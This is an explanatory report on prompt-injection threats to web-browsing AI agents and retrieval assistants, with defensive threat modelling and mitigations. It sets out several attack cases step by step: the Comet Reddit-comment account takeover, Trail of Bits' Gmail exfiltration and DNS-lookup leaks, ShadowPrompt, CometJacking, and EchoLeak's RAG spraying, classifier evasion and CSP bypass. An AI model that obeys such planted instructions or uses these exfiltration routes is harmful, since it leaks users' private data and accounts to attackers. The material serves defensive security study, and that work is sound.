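# Securing AI agents that browse the web: threat modelling, source policies and logging

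## How a browsing agent works and why the pages it reads can steer it

In a browsing agent, a language model opens web pages and chooses actions such as clicking, typing or sending requests to complete a task for a user. People use such agents to compare prices, fill in forms or collect information from many sites. A retrieval assistant is simpler. It answers questions from web pages, emails or files that other software fetches for it, and does not control a browser. "Agent" has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives a workable one: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to use and sets its access, whether or not it built the agent.

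Both kinds of system read text written by people whom neither the user nor the deployer knows. A web page can contain the site operator's text, a seller's listing, an advertisement and visitors' comments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found instructions aimed at language models that came from site operators, contributors and commenters. A model sometimes acts on such instructions as if its user had given them.

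### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program has to operate the browser for it. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for a browser toolset for its Claude models, describes how the two interact. The developer's program sends the model a request and a list of available actions, 27 by default, including opening an address, reading a page, clicking and taking a screenshot. The model replies with the name of an action and its details. The program carries out the action in a browser and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model replies in plain text instead of with another action. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle for a model that works from screenshots, where the program runs the requested clicks and keystrokes and returns a screenshot of the changed screen.

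Before each step, the model reads its context window, a single stretch of text and images that holds both instructions and fetched content. For example, if an employee has a shop's page for a kettle open and asks an agent to "summarise this product page", the context window contains the request and the content of the page.

1. The program fills the context window with the developer's standing instructions, the list of actions and the employee's sentence.
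2. The model chooses an action: get the text of the page.
3. The program runs the action and adds the result to the context window. The result contains the manufacturer's description, the price, the delivery terms and the customer reviews, one after another.
4. The model reads the whole window again, now with the page in it, and chooses what to do next. It may open a linked page of specifications, or it may write the summary and stop.

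Text written by strangers enters at step 3. Suppose one reviewer writes two sentences of praise for the kettle, then a notice that AI assistants must open the customer's account page and copy the delivery address into a new review before they summarise anything. A human shopper would find this odd and scroll on, but the model has both the notice and the employee's sentence in its context window when it chooses its next action. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* that an agent that summarises reviews has to read what strangers wrote, so leaving the reviews out would spoil many tasks. They trace the danger to the loop itself. The agent takes in untrusted content when it selects an action, so its actions are not fixed before it reads the pages.

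Besides review text, Anthropic's toolset returns the labels of links and buttons, the titles of open tabs and, if the developer enables it, the messages in the browser's error console. A site controls the wording of all of these, and of anything visible in a screenshot, so any of them can carry instructions to the agent. Text also tends to stay in the context window after the agent has read it. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interaction history" that such browsers keep, which leaves data from one page available to the agent after it moves to another.

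### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection, "injection" for short, is text placed in content an agent will read, written so that the model acts on it as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that attackers would type into the model themselves, which is direct prompt injection. The paper showed that an attacker needs no access to the system and can leave the text where the system will later fetch it. In one case, it tested the chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, which at the time could read the open page. Instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when a human visitor could not see them.

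*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent that acts for the user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no authority to direct the agent, but its words can still do so once they are in the context window. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they conflict with the developers' own.

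Telling the model whom to obey is not enough. Under OpenAI's guide, only direct instructions from the user count as permission. This rule settles who has authority, but the model must still work out from the text which words are the user's. Some users also delegate their authority. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who asks an agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. In that task, the agent is supposed to follow instructions in fetched content.

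Chow and colleagues distinguish two effects an injection can have, control-flow hijacking and outcome manipulation. In control-flow hijacking, the agent does something outside its task, such as opening the account page when the employee wanted a summary. In outcome manipulation, the agent still writes the summary, but the summary hides the kettle's faults or recommends a counterfeit. They rank hijacking as more severe. For a deployer whose staff make purchases or hiring decisions from agents' summaries, a corrupted result may still be the more likely loss, and it involves no unusual action that staff might notice.

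### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack on websites that use SQL, the language in which programs query databases. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on web security, explains in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* that the flaw arises when a program builds a query by joining a fixed command to whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` where the program expects a user name adds a condition that is always true, and the database may return every customer's record.

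A parameterised query prevents this attack. The programmer writes the command first, with a placeholder for the name, and passes the visitor's text separately. The database therefore treats the text only as a name, so it searches for a user literally called `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody. This works for any input, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, argues that parameterised queries, correctly applied, protect his systems completely, whereas a fix that worked 99% of the time would leave no online database safe.

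A language model has no such gap to fill, because it continues a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) that includes both the employee's sentence and the reviewer's notice. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully curable in the way SQL injection is, and advises reducing its likelihood and impact.

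Developers use role tags to mark where the system's instructions, the user's words and the results of actions begin and end, and they train the model to rank these parts. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how these tags are represented inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifier's score for reasoning was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% when the tags labelled the whole conversation as user text. The classifier also identified text phrased like a user's request as the user's when it was inside tags that mark web content.

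So the models relied far more on how a passage sounded than on its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate also rose with the confusion the classifier showed, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest. The gardening study used gpt-oss-20b, a small model with openly available weights, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest commercial models.

The flaw may not be inherent to every possible language model. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model's architecture to rotate the numerical representation of every data token, so that data and instructions differ from the first layer onward. The altered models separated the two better than ordinary ones, even without special safety training, but they still lack the guaranteed separation that a parameterised query provides.

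### Borrowed terms

Computer security has long used the term *confused deputy* for a component that is induced to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. The reviewer cannot open the employee's account page but the agent can, and the notice in the review is meant to make the agent use that access on the reviewer's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but, in his view, cannot fully repair a language model.

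A *trust boundary* is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The review crosses one when the program copies it from the shop's page into the context window. Another lies between the model's reply and the browser, where text is turned into a click.

*Least privilege* means giving a component only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. In OWASP's example, a website's login page needs to read the table of user names but never needs to change it, while the sign-up page needs to add rows.

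An *origin* is a website as browsers identify it, by scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. A shop's website counts as a different origin if the address uses https instead of http, uses port 8080 instead of 80, or omits the leading "www". The *same-origin policy* is the browser rule that stops scripts from one origin reading another's data. For example, it stops a script on a gossip site from reading the webmail in the next tab.

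The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but it does not stop a browsing agent from carrying data between origins. Wang and colleagues show that this can happen without an attacker. If a page displays another site's page in a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarise what is on screen and put the summary in a text box, the agent writes material from the framed site into the outer one. Nobody has authorised that transfer, whereas a user who copies text between sites by hand authorises it by doing so. An attacker can cause the same flow on purpose by placing an injection on a site that the agent visits after it has handled something private elsewhere. The agent then makes a transfer that the browser would have blocked if a script had attempted it.

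### What a hijacked agent could reach

The basic weakness varies little from product to product. *MUZZLE* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, notes that browser extensions and agents with their own browser share one architecture, in which untrusted content goes straight to the model that controls the next action. The possible damage varies more. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an injection with little effect on a tightly confined agent could lead to stolen data if the agent had broad access to files and stored credentials. Three deployments show the range of possible damage.

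A retrieval assistant that has no accounts and answers questions by searching the public web is the least exposed type of agent. If hijacked, it can mislead its user or pass on a phishing link. Greshake and colleagues found that an injected model might summarise its sources wrongly, show them selectively or run further searches for evidence in the attacker's favour. The only private material it can reach is what the user has typed or pasted into the conversation. To get this out, an attacker needs an outbound channel, meaning any way data can leave the agent's system, such as opening a link, loading an image or sending a form. Because a web address can itself carry data, OpenAI's guide counts visiting an address that contains sensitive data as a transmission. An assistant that also searches the company's mail or files still has no browser, but it can reach far more that is worth stealing.

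An agent in a separate cloud browser can take actions as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *computer using agent*, for example, uses a virtual mouse and keyboard on a virtual machine. If hijacked, such an agent could submit forms, post messages or download files, and it could reveal anything from the task description or the pages it had already visited. The employee's saved passwords and open sessions are in their own browser on another machine. However, if the employee logs in to a site inside the cloud browser, such as a supplier's portal, the agent can access that site too.

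An agent in an employee's logged-in browser can act as the employee on every site where they are signed in. The agent may be an extension, such as Claude for Chrome, or part of the browser itself, as in Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Because these sites treat the agent's clicks as the employee's own, the notice in the kettle review could have named the webmail, the payroll system or the customer database instead. Individual tools can extend the agent's access further. Anthropic warns that if a developer implements its optional file-upload action without restrictions, a malicious page could make the agent upload any file that the program can read.

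### What a threat model is

A threat model describes what could go wrong with a particular system and who could cause it. It lists the assets to protect, the entry points for hostile material, the adversaries who might send it, the paths from entry points to assets, the controls that block or narrow those paths, and the risk that remains once the controls are in place. For the kettle request, the delivery address is an asset, the review is an entry point, and the reviewer is the adversary. The path runs from the review into the context window, then to the account page, and out through the form for new reviews.

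Threat models for browsing agents differ on whether website operators can be trusted. Chow and colleagues assume that operators are honest and that attackers are outsiders such as commenters, third-party sellers and advertisers, and they leave outcome manipulation out of scope. Wang and colleagues allow the attacker to own the whole site. An agent that is safe under the first assumption may be unsafe under the second, and a deployer whose staff open search results from unfamiliar sites cannot reasonably assume that every operator is honest.

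## Attacks on browsers with built-in agents, and the trust boundaries they crossed

In August 2025 Brave, a browser maker, published a working attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes the attack, in which the attacker only has to post a comment on Reddit and needs no control over any website.

### From a Reddit comment to a one-time code

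1. The attacker posts a comment containing instructions to AI assistants and hides them behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.
2. A user who is logged in to Gmail opens the Reddit post in Comet and clicks the button that summarises the current page.
3. Comet sends part of the page, including the hidden text, to its language model along with the user's request.
4. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
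5. The agent opens Perplexity's login page at an address with an extra dot after the domain name. This counts as a different domain, so the user's existing login does not apply. The agent enters the email address, and Perplexity emails a one-time code to the user.
6. The agent opens Gmail and reads the code.
7. The agent replies to the attacker's comment with the email address and the code.

The attacker can then read the reply and take over the user's Perplexity account. The user does nothing after clicking the summary button. The same-origin policy does not block the attack because no script reads another site's data.

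Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave retested it on 28 July and found it incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its account a week later. Brave then added a note that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, Perplexity's head of communications said the company had fixed the vulnerability. Both accounts could be accurate if Perplexity fixed the flaw Brave reported but similar flaws remained. Two months after the August fix, Brave found a similar flaw that used screenshots. According to Willison, Comet's model picked up instructions from text in an image, although the text was too faint for a person to see.

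Before launching its Comet browser, Perplexity hired Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, to attack it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the exploits from that audit, which took place in April 2025. In each one, the user asked for a summary of the attacker's page, and Comet sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. The testers used four techniques, sometimes in combination: fake directions for summarising the page, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake messages from the user.

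In one exploit, the attacker wrote a page claiming that its text was split across several addresses. One of these redirected to Gmail, so the agent collected the inbox as if it were part of the text. The agent then sent the emails to the attacker's server by opening another page there with the emails included in the address. A filter that checked only the address before the redirect would have missed the visit to Gmail, because that address belonged to the attacker's site.

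Another exploit depended on spelling mistakes the testers had made by accident. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. An agent's refusal of one wording is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse a slightly different one. Perplexity's security lead credits the audit with helping to close these gaps before launch. But three months after the audit, Brave found its own way to access users' Gmail.

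### Trail of Bits' zones and flows

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) presents a more general threat model with four trust zones, based on attacks against several browsers. It does not name the products because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure. It shows which attacks are possible but gives no success rates.

- The chat context is the part of the agent on the user's side, including the conversation history and the loop that runs the agent's actions.
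- Third-party servers run the language model when another company provides it. Data sent there leaves the user's control.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user interacts with. Each is a zone of its own and may hold private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' sites and malicious documents.

Each of the agent's tools, such as those for opening pages or reading files, moves data between zones. Trail of Bits names four flows that can do harm. INJECTION brings untrusted material from the external network into the chat context. CTX_IN ("context in") brings private data from a browsing origin into the chat context, and from there to the model's provider if the model runs remotely. REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") uses data from the chat context to change something in a browsing origin, such as which account is logged in. CTX_OUT ("context out")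 sends data from the chat context to the external network, where an attacker can see it.

All four flows occur in Brave's attack on Comet. The hidden comment entered the chat context by INJECTION. The agent read the email address on the account page and the code in Gmail, which are both cases of CTX_IN. When it typed the address into Perplexity's login page, data moved from the chat into a browsing origin, which is REV_CTX_IN. The reply on Reddit was CTX_OUT because the attacker could read it.

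INJECTION alone is enough to produce false answers. Trail of Bits planted text in a PDF and in a gist, a text snippet hosted on GitHub, and got agents to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Agents also recommended an invented company that supposedly made AI training 100 times cheaper. As a cover story, the planted text instructed the agent to describe the document as a text about butterflies if the user asked for a summary.

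An attacker who adds CTX_OUT can steal the conversation. The testers had the agent put details from the chat into a web address and open it, much as attackers can leak data through links and images in a retrieval assistant. Restricting the agent to approved sites did not fully prevent this, because the testers could have it look up nonexistent subdomains of an approved domain, with the stolen data as part of the name. Anyone who could observe the unencrypted lookup could read the data. The testers also sent data out through Google searches by adding rare search terms that a site owner can monitor in Google's reporting tool.

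Cross-site theft also needs CTX_IN. The agents sent the user's cookies with their requests, so a malicious page could direct an agent to a service where the user was logged in and make it read and leak private data. In a variant that used web search, the agent searched for nearby restaurants and worked out the user's city from the personalised results.

Together, INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN can cause harm without immediately stealing anything. One malicious page made the agent open a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account was their own. The same combination can fill a user's browsing history with illegal sites.

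Trail of Bits compares these attacks with two older ones, cross-site scripting (XSS) and cross-site request forgery. In XSS, an attacker gets a script to run inside someone else's web page. In request forgery, a malicious site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, which accepts it because the visitor's cookies come with it. Many browsers with agents also run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches, so an injection could send the agent to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw and takes over the whole browser.

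### Separate browsers and narrow tools

The most direct remedy is to give the agent its own browser, without the user's cookies, history or stored site data. Trail of Bits recommends a separate browser instance or a minimal, sandboxed browser engine. In Brave's attack, such an agent would have reached Gmail's login page instead of the inbox. Isolating the agent this way removes CTX_IN from logged-in sites and REV_CTX_IN into the user's accounts. INJECTION and CTX_OUT remain, so a hijacked agent could still give false answers or leak what the user had typed into the chat.

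The drawback is that the agent cannot use accounts where the user is already logged in, and that access is much of the appeal of a browser with an agent. Users could log in again inside the agent's browser when a task requires it, but that adds an extra step and, as with a cloud browser, exposes the account again. The loss is small for a deployer whose staff mostly want the agent to read and summarise public pages. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib similarly ask whether an agent needs access to email and every logged-in site just to summarise Reddit discussions. They would separate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing clearly enough that nobody could start an agentic session by accident.

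A second remedy is to replace broad tools with narrow ones. The agent might get one tool for Gmail and another for the company calendar, each with limited functions, instead of a tool that can open any page. An injection can then misuse only those functions. But a deployer may need dozens of such tools, and the agent will be of little use on a site without one.

Trail of Bits also suggests showing users the exact text the model will receive, so that hidden instructions become visible. This may work for a short message, but Trail of Bits expects users to approve long documents without reading them properly.

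### Extending the same-origin policy to agents

Trail of Bits' most ambitious proposal extends the same-origin policy to the agent's requests. The browser keeps a list of origins for each chat session. It adds the origin of every page the agent's tools load and counts each attached file as a separate origin. The number of origins on the list determines which requests the agent may make.

Suppose an employee wants an agent to buy a kettle for the office.

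A new session has **no origin**. The agent may open any site or search the web, because no outside text has entered the chat and so no outsider can have influenced the request.

When an agent limited to one origin opens a shop's page, it can then send requests only to that shop. It can read the specifications and reviews and put a kettle in the basket. If a review contains an instruction to open Gmail, the browser blocks the request, but it also blocks a legitimate request to open a second shop and compare prices.

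The employee attaches a PDF of the company's purchasing rules, so the list now contains two origins, the shop and the file. The agent can no longer make any requests, even to the shop, because the browser cannot determine whether the page or the PDF prompted a given request. The agent can still report whether the kettle complies with the rules, but it cannot order the kettle.

Search results contain text from many sites, so Trail of Bits treats web search as a tool with multiple origins and allows it only when the list is empty. Read strictly, this means an agent that has searched the web cannot then open any of the results. The rule would also prevent an agent from copying an order number from an email into a supplier's form, or from following a checkout to a payment provider's site. Staff could start a new session for each site and carry information between sessions by hand, but many of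 them want the agent to do that work.

Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible, which seems too generous given how many ordinary tasks involve two sites. The rule would still have stopped Brave's attack early, because the agent could not have opened the Perplexity account page after reading Reddit.

The extended rule offers much less protection when the hostile text and the private data are on the same site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent looked up contact names or snippets of other messages. If the agent had a tool for typing into the page, it could also send these out through the Instagram chat. That version of the attack stays within one origin, so the extended rule would allow it. The rule would also allow the attack in the earlier kettle review, which used only the shop's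 own pages.

Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard labels each piece of data with the origin of the page it came from. If the agent turns the data into something new, such as a summary or an average, the system asks the agent which labelled items it used and gives the result their labels. Before the agent writes anything into a page, ordinary code compares the labels with the page's origin. If they differ, the browser pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer. The researchers rejected a rule based on every origin the agent has seen, because it would flag harmless actions. For example, an agent that had visited one site and then copied text between two pages of a second site would trigger a warning about the first.

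They added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, and ran it on test pages designed to move private data from one site to another. The share of runs with a forbidden transfer fell to zero. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, with no statistically significant loss in how well the agent completed them. With the two stronger models they tried, the agent's labels closely matched those of human annotators, with average scores of at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match.

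SOPGuard would let the employee compare two shops, but it relies on the model's judgement to label each summary, and that same model may just have read an injection. Wang and colleagues describe the check for tools that fill in or type text, whereas Trail of Bits got data out by having agents open a web address, so a deployer would need the check to cover both kinds of action. The design also depends on users reading each warning before approving an action.

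### Seven browsers compared

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how far seven commercial browsers keep sites apart when an agent is at work. They ran the tests at the University of Washington in late January and early February 2026, using simple pages about a person called Alice hosted on two domains. Each page named different animals that she likes. One page said that Alice likes cats and displayed, in a frame, a page from the other domain that said she likes horses. If the agent answered that Alice likes horses, it had read content from another origin. They counted a single success as proof that an agent could do something, and they repeated failed attempts at least three times.

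| Browser | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks | Types when the page's text says to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
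| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Four browsers (Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet) could both read another site's frame and type into a page, the two abilities an attacker needs. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, the same-origin policy in these browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. Google's design for Chrome limits its agent to sets of origins related to the task, but they could not establish how Chrome decides which origins are related.

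The researchers completed an attack only on Atlas. Their page displayed a frame from another origin and contained a simplified injection. When the user asked for a summary, the agent included the frame's content and typed the result into a form, which submitted itself to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame stealing from the page around it. This version is the more realistic threat, because modern sites generally do not show secret information when another site frames them, while many pages carry advertisements in frames. A malicious advertisement on a webmail page could steal content from the user's messages.

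For Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers showed that the conditions for the attack existed but did not find an injection that worked. They tried only basic ones because they were not aiming to invent better injections. Wang and colleagues have since made injections work against Comet and Atlas. They first had the agent handle private data on an imitation of a site such as a bank or pharmacy, then sent it to an imitation of a public site containing a handwritten injection. Comet running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the private data into the second page in 92 of 150 runs, and Atlas did so in 99 of 150. A run counted as a leak only if the leaked data matched the target exactly. Each pair of site types was tried only three times, so the totals are more informative than the result for any one pair. On imitation Google Forms, where the attacker can control the whole page,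 Atlas leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs.

An injection detector would not reliably make up for the missing separation. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on pages with and without injections. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the hostile pages on any type of site but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones. BrowseSafe, whose authors include Perplexity's security lead, missed 41% to 64% of the hostile pages.

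A ranking by frame access does not fully capture two findings in the University of Washington study. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read a typed password that the screen showed only as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own JavaScript in a page, including in frames from other sites. The researchers used this ability to change the text of an outer page through instructions in a frame, although Claude first asked the user to confirm. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn the public particularly against Claude for Chrome for this reason, while the paper recommends that users avoid all browsers with agents for now.

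The study also describes a risk that doesn't require injection. Some agents remember earlier chats and draw on them when the user is on another site. For example, near the end of the tests, Comet listed animals from several of the pages it had visited. If an agent once summarised a phishing site that imitated the user's bank, and the user later asks for the bank's phone number, the agent could give the fraudster's number because it no longer connects the number with the site it came from.

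The researchers reported their findings to every vendor more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the report and sent thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined it because it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the researchers finished the paper. A later University of Washington news article reports that Perplexity also declined the report and that the other two did not respond. Microsoft, whose Edge was among the more restricted browsers, partly funded the research through gifts. OpenAI's objection was reasonable for a demonstration with a simplified injection, but it is weaker now that Wang and colleagues have recorded 99 leaks. Kaul Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas. The ones it adopted did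 not keep sites apart in Agent Mode.

These results go out of date quickly. Chrome with Gemini could not type into pages in the researchers' first experiments, but it gained that ability when Google released Auto Browse during the study. In August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs claimed to have hijacked the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Atlas and Claude's extension without the user clicking anything. Callahan, who reported the claim for the news site Forkast, adds that some vendors declined to issue a patch.

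### ShadowPrompt: a website's text in the user's place

In the attacks on Comet and Atlas, the agent read hostile text as part of a page and mistook it for an instruction. Koi Security, a company that monitors browser extensions, found an attack that did not depend on this mistake. The attack, ShadowPrompt, targeted Claude's extension for Chrome, which had more than three million users, and delivered a website's text to Claude as a request from the user. The Hacker News (2026) reported the flaw in March, after Anthropic had fixed it.

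The attack combined two ordinary programming errors. The first was in the extension's onboarding feature, which let Claude's website send the extension a prompt to carry out. The extension accepted these prompts from any subdomain, not just the main site. The second was a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw in a CAPTCHA supplied by an outside company, Arkose Labs, and hosted on one of those subdomains. An old version of the CAPTCHA was still online. It accepted messages from any website without checking the sender and inserted their text into its own page, where any code in the text would run.

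An attacker's page could therefore load the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame and send it a message containing a script. The script ran on the trusted subdomain and passed a prompt to the extension, which gave it to Claude as if it were the user's own request. The user only had to visit the attacker's page. In a demonstration, Koi Security stole a token that gave lasting access to a Google account, and it says an attacker could also have read files in Google Drive or sent emails as the user.

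Even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from web content would have obeyed the attacker, because the extension presented the attacker's text as the user's prompt. Unlike the weakness in Comet, this flaw could be fixed completely. Koi Security reported it on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic changed the extension to accept prompts only from the exact origin of Claude's main site. Arkose Labs repaired the CAPTCHA on 19 February, which also protected users who still had an older version of the extension.

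A deployer who lists only the pages an agent reads would miss the entry point in this case. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concludes that the trust boundary includes every origin that the vendor's code trusts, even if another company wrote the software running there. A deployer can ask a vendor which origins are allowed to send commands to its agent, and check that staff have installed the corrected version.

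Comet had a comparable flaw, which the security company LayerX called CometJacking. According to a report quoted in Schneier's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, the attacker put instructions into a parameter of a web address, and Comet processed them when a user opened the link. The instructions directed the agent to its own memory and to connected services such as email and calendar, so the attacker did not need to plant any text on a page.

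## EchoLeak: how a retrieval assistant could leak internal files

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. The flaw let an outsider steal a company's internal data by sending one email to an employee. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a retrieval assistant. When an employee asks a question, it searches the mail, files, internal sites and chats that the employee can open.

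*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team carried out the attack. The account below uses an invented question about leave as an example.

1. The attacker sends the employee a long email made up of many sections. Each has a heading on a common office topic, such as leave of absence, and each contains the same instructions.
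2. Some days later the employee asks Copilot how to apply for leave. The search returns a section of the attacker's email along with the company's own documents, and all of it goes into the context window.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in the context window and writes an image into its answer, with that information in the image's web address.
4. The employee's browser displays the answer and requests the image automatically. The request goes to a Microsoft Teams service, which fetches the attacker's address on the browser's behalf.
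5. The attacker reads the information in the log of their own server.

Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee need not open the email or click on anything, though the employee must ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. The email also contained a request, supposedly for compliance reasons, never to refer to it, so Copilot did not name it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on published material, notes that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

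### Severity, fix and exploitation

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory (CVE-2025-32711) on 11 June. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both assessments describe an easy attack over the network that needs no privileges or user action. Microsoft's score is higher because it counts harm beyond the flawed component and some loss of data integrity as well as confidentiality.

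Nobody has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Customers could not easily have checked this, because an attack would have left little for an employee to notice.

### Outside email in the search index

Copilot's search was the first boundary to fail. It treated any email sent to an employee as company knowledge that might answer the employee's questions, even though anyone who knows the employee's address can send one.

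An attacker still has to get the assistant to retrieve the email. Search systems of this kind usually split a document into pieces and convert each piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. They then retrieve the pieces whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A short email on one topic is retrieved only for questions on that topic, so an attacker can send a long email with a section for each of many topics, which is retrieved far more often. Ravia calls this technique "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved text.

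The team also considered a subtler version, in which the attacker changes a few characters in each copy of the instructions. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, such changes made a text less similar to its original than "Greeting card messages" is to "Exploring philosophy of science", though a language model could probably still read the altered text. Microsoft does not publish which embedding model Copilot uses, so the team could not tune this version to Copilot, and the plain headings worked well enough.

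Microsoft had a classifier at this boundary, trained to recognise injections. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Ordinary work emails often contain requests to the recipient, so a filter that blocked every such email would block much of a company's mail.

Excluding outside email from the search is a more dependable control. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. They suggest searching only internal sources by default and adding outside mail when the user asks for it. This would suit a finance team that mostly consults its own documents, but the assistant would be much less useful to a sales team that needs to search customer email.

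The discoverers have given conflicting accounts of whether customers could have blocked the attack with a setting in 2025. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented it. According to the Q&A on Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page, Copilot's default configuration was to blame, and organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. A deployer should therefore test the setting by emailing from an outside account and asking the assistant about the email's contents.

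### Outside text and internal files in one context window

The second failure came when Copilot put the attacker's email and the company's files into the same context window. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is a confused deputy problem because the attacker could not open the files but Copilot could.

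The attack could leak anything in the context window, including the earlier conversation, the retrieved documents and the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker got whatever the employee's questions had brought up, from a holiday policy to a draft acquisition agreement. Tighter permissions reduce this loss. Customers can also label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them (Microsoft, 2025).

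Reddy and Gujral also propose wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model never to obey anything between them. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a model may obey the tagged text anyway. Provenance labels avoid that weakness because ordinary code keeps them outside the model. Aim's co-founder Gruss told Fortune (2025) that a long-term fix would require a fundamental redesign of how developers build agents.

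### Images from an allowed address

After the model obeyed the injection, the attack still had to get the data out. Microsoft had two defences against this, and the team bypassed both.

The first obstacle was a Microsoft filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, in which a link's address can appear either next to the link's text or on a separate line further down. The filter recognised only the first form, so the team could use the second to place a working link in the answer, though the employee still had to click on it. Writing an image the same way removed the need for a click, because browsers load images as soon as they display a page.

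The second obstacle was a Content Security Policy, a list of domains that a website sends to the browser. The site's pages may load images and other content only from those domains. The attacker's domain was not on Copilot's list, so the browser refused to load the image. But the list included many of Microsoft's own domains, and the team searched them for a service that would fetch any address it received. They first found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a preview service in Teams that needed no invitation, so the browser could send a request to Teams, which would then contact the attacker's server.

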